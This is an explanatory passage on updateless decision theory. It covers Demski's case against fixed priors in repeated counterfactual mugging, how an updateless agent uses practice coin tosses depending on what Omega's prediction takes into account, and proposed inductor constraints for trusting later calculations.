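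Demski's *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* (2024) begins with a case that challenges the use of a fixed prior. Omega tosses a coin, the agent loses, and she pays. A week later, Omega asks her to pay again, explaining that it is using the same toss. She knows she lost, but by her original prior the chance that the coin favoured her is still one half, so she calculates that she should pay again. At $100 a week, she would lose $5,200 in a year on a single toss.

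In a comment on the same post, one of the proposal's originators mentions that the agent's prior might change if she becomes aware of a new possibility or reflects on how she ought to set priors. Omega's return doesn't obviously make her aware of a new possibility. To stop paying, she would probably have to conclude that one half was the wrong prior for this coin, and explain why the same reasoning didn't apply when Omega first asked her.

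### Using what the predictor uses

Demski and colleagues suggest a different test of whether an agent should act on information. In their version of counterfactual mugging, Omega asks for $10 if a coin lands heads, and may give the agent $100 if it lands tails. The coin is biased, and every possible bias is equally likely. Omega lets the agent watch some practice tosses before the real one. Whether the agent should act on what she learns from them depends on how Omega decides whether to give the $100.

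- **Omega considers what she would have done after the practice tosses she actually saw.** She should use them to estimate the bias, and pay if the chance of heads is below 10/11. If nine practice tosses all land heads, she estimates the chance at exactly 10/11 and is indifferent. After ten heads in a row, she should refuse.
- **Omega considers what she would have done after every series of practice tosses she might have seen.** It gives her the $100 with a probability equal to the overall chance that she would have paid. She should pay whatever she sees, because the coin is fair on average over all the possible biases.

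An updateless agent therefore uses the practice tosses in the first game and ignores them in the second, without a separate rule about which evidence to use. It acts as if it had updated whenever its response to one series of tosses has no effect on what it gets after another. If the same were true of calculations, the agent could use most of what it learned later, so its poor early beliefs would matter less. For a logical coin, it would need to work out which calculations Omega takes into account in its prediction.

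Demski and his co-authors don't yet know how to achieve this. An ordinary updateless agent has a list of possible observations, and its policy gives a response to each. An agent that is calculating has no such list, because its beliefs change even when it observes nothing. They propose treating all of its beliefs at a given moment as the observation. But a sentence that lists every probability the inductor has assigned so far is much longer than any sentence it has assigned a probability to, so the agent has no probability for the observations its policy is supposed to cover.

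Eisenstat has proposed a modified inductor to deal with this. It places extra constraints on beliefs about these very long sentences, so that each change of belief counts as an ordinary update on an observation. The agent must also have reasonable beliefs about what would follow from its responses to those observations. Soto suggested requiring an agent that believes a general statement to believe each instance of it too, including instances too long for the inductor to have considered. Demski and his co-authors conjecture that some combination of such constraints would let an updateless agent trust its own later calculations, but they haven't proved it.
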